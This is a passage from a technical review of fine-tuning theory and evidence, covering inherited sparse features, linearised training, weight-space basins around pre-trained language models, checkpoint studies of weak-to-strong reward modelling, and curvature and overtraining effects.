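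This product makes gradient descent favour coefficients that start away from zero. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, a new coefficient takes a long time to appear. An inherited coefficient can change at once. In the limit where the two layers start out balanced, noise-free training converges to the coefficient vector that fits the data with the smallest penalty. A new coefficient adds its absolute value to the penalty, an inherited one adds nothing if it keeps its sign, and an inherited one that reverses sign adds twice its absolute value. The size of the inherited coefficients has no effect in this limit.

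Without noise, fine-tuning recovers the target exactly from about

*q* + *f*₀ + *g* log *d*

samples, where *f*₀ is the number of irrelevant coefficients in the inherited list and *g* is the number of relevant ones that are missing or have the wrong sign. The table applies this formula to *d* = 10,000 and *q* = 100, leaving out constants.

| Inherited list | Samples |
|---|---|
| Empty | 1,020 |
| 90 relevant coefficients, all signs correct | 190 |
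| The same 90 and 50 irrelevant ones | 240 |
| 90 relevant coefficients, 10 with the wrong sign | 280 |

For a linear target, pre-training saves at most a factor of about log *d*, because there is no long search phase to remove. This is much less than the factor of *d* that a good start can save for a cubic single-index model.

With noisy labels, training to the end fits the noise and brings in spurious features, so the learner has to stop early. Declèves and colleagues prove that, at moderate noise levels, training finds all the relevant coefficients before it adds any new irrelevant ones. Their sample count then includes two extra terms, *g*² and *gf*₀, which they believe a better proof could remove. Irrelevant coefficients already in the inherited list may survive, because training does not penalise them. The weighted Lasso, a regression method with a smaller but non-zero penalty on inherited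 coefficients, can remove them.

The learner uses the data to decide when to stop. Before adding a coefficient that was not inherited, it checks whether the gradient for that coefficient is larger than noise alone would produce. This test works because the label noise is independent of the inputs. It would not distinguish a weak supervisor's systematic errors from signal.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar network, but one whose output is reset to zero before fine-tuning, with only the first-layer weights kept. In this setting the size of the inherited coefficients does matter, because larger ones make a feature easier to reuse. The scale of the weights at the start of pre-training also matters. If it is large everywhere, fine-tuning treats inherited and new features alike. If it is smaller in the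 first layer than in the second, the network can favour inherited features while still selecting only the few that the task needs. This works best when the new task uses only some of the old features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same scales affect generalisation in image classifiers and in transformers that learn modular arithmetic.

### Staying close to the start

Some theories of fine-tuning require the model to stay close to its pre-trained parameters, where its output is almost a linear function of the change in those parameters. Fitting a linear function with the squared loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a bad region.

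In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) enforce this closeness with a penalty of (κ/2) times the squared distance from the pre-trained parameters. Suppose that within a ball of radius *R* around the start, the outputs change by at most *S* times the change in the parameters, and that the initial error is *E*₀. They show that training then moves the parameters by at most 2*SE*₀/κ. Setting κ = 2*SE*₀/*R* therefore keeps training inside the ball. A better pre-trained model has a smaller *E*₀, so it needs a weaker penalty.

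In this theory, the radius is that of a ball around the start, and it depends on how quickly the network's gradients change. The theory's bound on the gap between the real network and its linear version grows in proportion to training time, so it does not guarantee that the two agree after long training.

Being close to the start is useful only if a good solution is nearby. In our calculation for the cubic single-index model with spike-free inputs, the best linear correction to the direction **w** can remove 95 per cent of the initial error when the start is 10 degrees from the target, 60 per cent at 30 degrees, and only 8 per cent at 60 degrees. Full non-linear training can reach the target from all three angles, so the linear theory needs a much closer start.

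In experiments with LoRA on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, increasing κ from 0 to 10 cut the distance to the start from 0.96 to 0.35 on a grammar task, while accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. The gap between the network's outputs and those of its linear version fell only from 1.47 to 1.12. On a sentiment task, the gap rose from 2.79 to 3.40 before a stronger penalty reduced it. These results show that a good solution exists near the start for both tasks, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear.

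Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bound the training error using the eigenvalues of a matrix that compares the network's gradients on different examples. In their experiments, the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the upper bound was barely lower than the error from predicting zero everywhere.

The table compares the main models, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the final accuracy.

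| Model | Main assumptions | What the start must supply | Cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known subspace (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) | Even polynomial link, accurate supervisor, inputs mostly in the subspace | A subspace of dimension *s* that contains the target | *s*^(3/2) supervisor labels |
| Correction along the frozen vector (Nwemadji and colleagues) | Linear link, correct labels | A fraction *a* of the target, not too close to 1 | *d*, times 1/(1 − *a*)² when *a* is near 1 |
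| Shift away from known features (Dayi and Chen) | Perpendicular shift of limited size, correct labels | The weights of all *h* neurons | *d* · *h*³ or *d* · *h*⁴ |
| List of features (Declèves and colleagues) | Sparse linear target, Gaussian inputs | A list with few omissions, wrong signs or irrelevant entries | *q* + *f*₀ + *g*, plus *g*² + *g**f*₀ with noise |
| Linearised network (Rahimi Afzal and colleagues) | Smooth network, squared loss, penalty on distance | A good solution close to the start | No sample count proved |

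## Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the target direction inside a real language model, so researchers cannot set the starting angle to it as they can in a simulation. Yao and colleagues vary the amount of pre-training instead, by fine-tuning copies of two models saved at many points in the process. Other researchers measure how far they can move a finished model's weights before it loses its abilities, or how often a random change improves it. The results suggest that pre-training makes later learning much easier, but none of these studies measures an angle to a concept.

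### Fine-tuning hundreds of checkpoints

The saved copies, called checkpoints, come from two open models with about seven billion parameters each: 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors are models from the same families with about one billion parameters. The task is reward modelling, in which a model is given a user's message and two replies and predicts which reply the dataset marks as better. The two datasets are HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness, and CAI-Harmless, which covers harmlessness. Yao and colleagues take 4,000 examples with correct labels from each dataset, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing. Each student trains once on the supervisor's labels, in 250 steps of 16 examples, and the published curves average five runs.

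The curves have the same general shape for both models and both datasets. Accuracy is poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rises, then levels off and fluctuates. Pythia students fail to beat their supervisor at roughly the first 15 checkpoints.

Those 15 checkpoints cover less than 3 per cent of pre-training. Pythia has checkpoints at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, so the fifteenth is at step 4,000. The supervisor stays the same throughout, so the early failures show that a large model that has barely learned to process text cannot beat a competent small one. This is evidence that pre-training is necessary here, but almost any theory of pre-training would predict it.

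Yao and colleagues call the rise a phase transition, although they also describe it as progressive. They attribute the plateau to the supervisor's errors and compare it to the error floor in their theorem. But the theorem's floor limits progress within a single fine-tuning run, while this plateau extends across runs that start from different checkpoints. A plateau would also appear if further pre-training had stopped improving the features that matter for the task. Training on correct labels could distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy should keep rising with pre-training if only the supervisor's errors limit it. Yao and colleagues trained such models, but their curves compare the students only with the supervisor.

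### Linear probes and pre-training loss

Yao and colleagues also consider two possible predictors of a checkpoint's success. The first is the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier that they fit to the model's last-layer activations using correct labels. The second is the model's ordinary evaluation loss, which measures how well it predicts text.

The table gives the results for the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. The rank correlation measures only how similarly two quantities rank the checkpoints. The table omits its sign, which is negative for the loss.

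| Student and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The paper's conclusion that probes predict success substantially better than the loss does holds for Pythia, but the OLMo results are mixed. For OLMo, the loss has a slightly higher R² than the probes on HH-RLHF and a higher rank correlation on CAI-Harmless. R² also understates how well the loss predicts success when the relationship is not linear. For Pythia on CAI-Harmless, for example, the loss explains only 26 per cent of the variation but still orders the checkpoints fairly well.

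All the reported p-values are below 0.001, but the usual tests treat the checkpoints as independent, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Many quantities also improve together early in pre-training, and eleven of Pythia's first 50 checkpoints come from its first 512 steps. A correlation among later checkpoints, after the initial rise, would be more informative.

### Did the backbone stay frozen?

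The checkpoint study's implications for basins depend on which weights Yao and colleagues trained. Their main text describes a linear output layer on a "frozen backbone", meaning fine-tuning leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

If so, the experiment cannot test for a basin. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is convex in the weights of a linear output layer, so gradient descent can approach the lowest possible loss from any start. Checkpoints would then differ only in the quality of their features. The student would be a linear probe trained on the supervisor's labels, so its accuracy should correlate with that of a probe trained on correct labels. It could still beat the supervisor if a linear function of its features cannot reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, as in the theory of Charikar and colleagues.

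The appendix is less clear. They attach a linear layer and fine-tune the models with a learning rate of 0.00001, but they don't mention freezing any weights. That rate is more common for training a whole network than for training a new linear layer. They also say the study took months of computation, whereas a frozen network needs to process each example only once. Both details suggest that they may have trained all the weights, but neither is conclusive.

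Training all the weights makes the problem non-convex, so the starting point could matter. But a later checkpoint has both better features and a different position in weight space, and the accuracy curves combine the two effects. Comparing full training with training only a linear layer at every checkpoint would help separate them, because better features alone should help the linear layer too.

### How far a finished model's weights can move

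In 2020, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang also studied basins directly in weight space, using image classifiers. They fine-tuned two copies of one pre-trained network and found no barrier of high loss on the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights. They did find such a barrier between networks trained from random weights.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to every weight of a chat model and measures what the model can still do. It tests Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama and Mistral models with about 8 billion. For Qwen2.5-7B, scores on maths and general knowledge do not change until the noise per weight exceeds 0.0015. The coding score falls from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The smallest model has hardly any flat region, meaning a range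 of noise that leaves its scores unchanged. The largest model's flat region is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

Part of this flatness arises because benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, so a small loss of confidence doesn't change the score. When Chen and colleagues measure the likelihood of the correct answers instead, the landscape is smooth and has no sharp edge. They argue that scoring is only part of the explanation, because noisy copies often reword an answer without changing its meaning.

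Noise of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights moves the model a distance of 0.003 × √(7 billion), or about 251. Chen and colleagues treat this as the radius of the basin and compare it with the distances fine-tuning covers.

| Change | Distance in weight space |
|---|---|
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version distilled from DeepSeek | 359 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version | 152 |
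| Between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.07 |

The paper concludes that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although the distilled model is outside the radius. More importantly, the radius applies only to random directions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights about 3,500 times less than the random noise does, yet the model's safety collapses rapidly in that direction. In the worst direction found by search, a very small move eliminates every ability.

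Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds in every direction for a smoothed model, whose weights get fresh noise before each answer. With noise of 0.003 and an initial score of 0.9, the bound guarantees almost nothing beyond a distance of about 0.01. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moves the weights 300 times that distance.

The basin in these experiments is the set of weights at which a model keeps the abilities it already has. A model could have a wide basin of this kind and still fail to learn a new concept, so we can't infer from the radius of 251 where fine-tuning has to start to learn one.

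### Random changes that help

Random noise can also improve a pre-trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add noise of 0.001 per weight to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and count how many of the perturbed copies do better on a given task. The share that improves rises steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies are better at one task and worse at others.

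A training method based on this generates thousands of random copies, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among them. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it matches or beats standard reinforcement learning in most tests, with equal training compute. Much of the gain can come from better formatting. On grade-school maths problems, 50 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model reach 86.7 per cent accuracy, of which 19.0 points come from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original model got wrong.

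The method depends on pre-training. Starting from random weights, it scores close to zero at every model size, and it also fails for the smallest pre-trained model, GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. Gan and Isola find a similar pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pre-training, small random changes to the network's weights hardly alter its predictions. After training on several types of curve, some random changes make it much better at continuing a straight line. A network trained only on straight lines is already nearly perfect at this task, and no change helps.

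These results are stronger evidence that good solutions lie close to pre-trained weights than the checkpoint study is, because the same search succeeds from the pre-trained start and fails from the other. They do not show that gradient descent would move towards those solutions.

They also fit poorly with the picture of a single target direction. Suppose **w** has an overlap of 0.5 with **v\*** in 10,000 dimensions and we move it in a random direction perpendicular to itself. To raise the overlap to 0.55, that direction would need an overlap of at least 0.23 with **v\***, which is 23 times the typical value. No realistic number of guesses would find such a direction. If random guessing works in billions of dimensions, very many directions must improve the score. Gan and Isola suggest that what matters for a task is low-dimensional, so many different weight changes can have the same useful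 effect.

Such improvements are compatible with the flat basins of Chen and colleagues, because a landscape can be nearly flat in a typical direction and still contain many directions that improve performance. Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.001 left the benchmark scores of Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged, but they plot one random direction per model and benchmark, while Gan and Isola look for the best of a thousand or more.

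### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

In the single-index model, more unlabelled data can only bring the PCA start closer to the spike, but more pre-training can make a real language model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B fine-tuned to follow instructions, with the best learning rate chosen for each. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction-following and about 2 per cent lower on standard benchmarks. Its benchmark scores were roughly level with those of a checkpoint pre-trained on half as much text.

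Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the plateau in the checkpoint study. When they trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pre-training kept improving its performance on the new task but caused larger losses on some of the old ones.

To look for a cause, they pre-trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added noise to the weights. The same amount of noise worsened a model's text prediction more the longer the model had trained. Eventually this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement in the base model, so noisy copies of longer-trained models predicted text worse than noisy copies of models trained for less time. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. They also proved that it occurs in a simple linear network.

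The result from Springer and colleagues seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who report that the basin widens during pre-training and suggest that over-training might make models more robust. The two groups trained different models. Springer and colleagues also scaled the noise to the size of each parameter's initial values, while Chen and colleagues used the same amount of noise for every weight. Neither result gives a general rule for larger models.

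The learning rate may explain part of the sensitivity. Along a direction with curvature *h*, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η*h*, so the distance grows with each step if *h* is above 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which allows the model to settle where the curvature is higher. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this leaves the model more vulnerable to large steps during fine-tuning.

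Four models with one billion parameters each were fine-tuned at a range of learning rates, which set the step size. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with larger steps had forgotten more of their general abilities. The outcome therefore depends on the step size as well as the starting point, as in the single-index simulations.

### Curvature around the start

The convergence theorem relies on positive curvature near the target. Most curvature measurements in language models come from near the pre-trained start instead, and they do not show a simple bowl.

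*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss in a small subspace while a model learns to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the pre-trained start, the Hessian has eight negative eigenvalues in this subspace, so the loss is not convex there. By the middle of training, all the curvatures in the subspace are positive for corrections of rank 64 to 256. A correction of rank 4 retains some weak negative curvature and ends with a higher loss.

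Negative curvature at the start is not evidence against a basin of attraction. Training in the cubic single-index model can also start outside the convex region and then move into it.

*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) estimates the curvature of the loss along 8,000 random directions for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification. The estimates range from strongly negative to strongly positive and vary by eight orders of magnitude. Some of this variation may be numerical error, because the standard estimate divides a small difference in loss by the squared step size, which is 10⁻⁸ here. An error of 0.001 in the loss therefore changes the estimate by about 100,000.

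By contrast, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, suggest that pre-trained models already lie in "relatively flat basins". They base this on a preliminary analysis of the Hessian's trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A small trace does not imply convexity, because positive and negative curvatures can cancel.

Their main experiments show that a shared start does not determine where training ends. They fine-tuned the language models RoBERTa and OPT with a zeroth-order method, which estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at two nearby points. In some runs, they also clipped (limited) each example's influence. When RoBERTa was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the clipped and unclipped runs took distinct paths from the same pre-trained weights. The clipped runs ended with higher accuracy,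 about 83 per cent compared with 81 per cent, but also with a higher loss.

Gollapudi and colleagues prove that clipping changes the average update, so clipped training generally does not stop where ordinary training stops. The two solutions therefore need not lie in separate basins of a single loss.

### Why a weight distance is not an angle to a concept

Distances in weight space can be converted into degrees, but the resulting angles are not comparable with those in the theory. They are angles between two settings of the whole network, whereas the theory uses the angle between a learner's direction and a concept. The two can still look similar in size. If a typical weight in a 7-billion-parameter model has size 0.02, the vector of all its weights has length about 1,700, and a random move of length 251 turns that vector by about 8.5 degrees, while the certified radii are a few degrees.

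The size of a weight change does not determine its effect on a given concept. A change may rotate the direction that represents that concept, rotate a different one, or have no effect on the model's outputs. The harmful fine-tuning in the earlier table moves the weights only a tiny distance but has a large effect on one kind of behaviour, while random noise can move them a long way with little effect on any behaviour.

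Like the angles between query vectors, weight distances depend on how the network stores a function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, so only their product matters. With *a* = *b* = 1, increasing *b* by 0.1 raises the output by 10 per cent. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, the model computes the same function, but the same change doubles the output. Large networks have many such equivalent settings, so there is no single set of target weights from which to measure an angle, and a radius measured at one setting need not hold at another.

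Rofin and colleagues come closest to making the missing measurement. They find the main directions in which a model's activations vary before and after fine-tuning, and compute the average angle between the two subspaces that these directions span. The angle grows rapidly in the first steps of fine-tuning, and higher learning rates give a larger angle at the same training loss. The angle measures how far fine-tuning rotates a model's features, but not whether they rotate towards the target concept.

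To measure how wide the region of convergence is, researchers would have to choose a concept, a layer and an inner product, and estimate the target direction from a large set of correct labels. They could then make copies of one model that have identical features but output directions at different angles from the target, such as 30, 50, 70 and 85 degrees. Fine-tuning every copy on the same data would show which starts succeed. The experiment would have to train more than a linear output layer, because a linear output layer trained alone with the cross-entropy loss can succeed from any angle.

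The theory's central prediction is that the critical angle stays fixed as the dimension grows, which could be tested by repeating the experiment in networks of different widths. Recording the distance in weight space during the same runs would also show how many degrees correspond to each unit of distance along the paths that fine-tuning takes.
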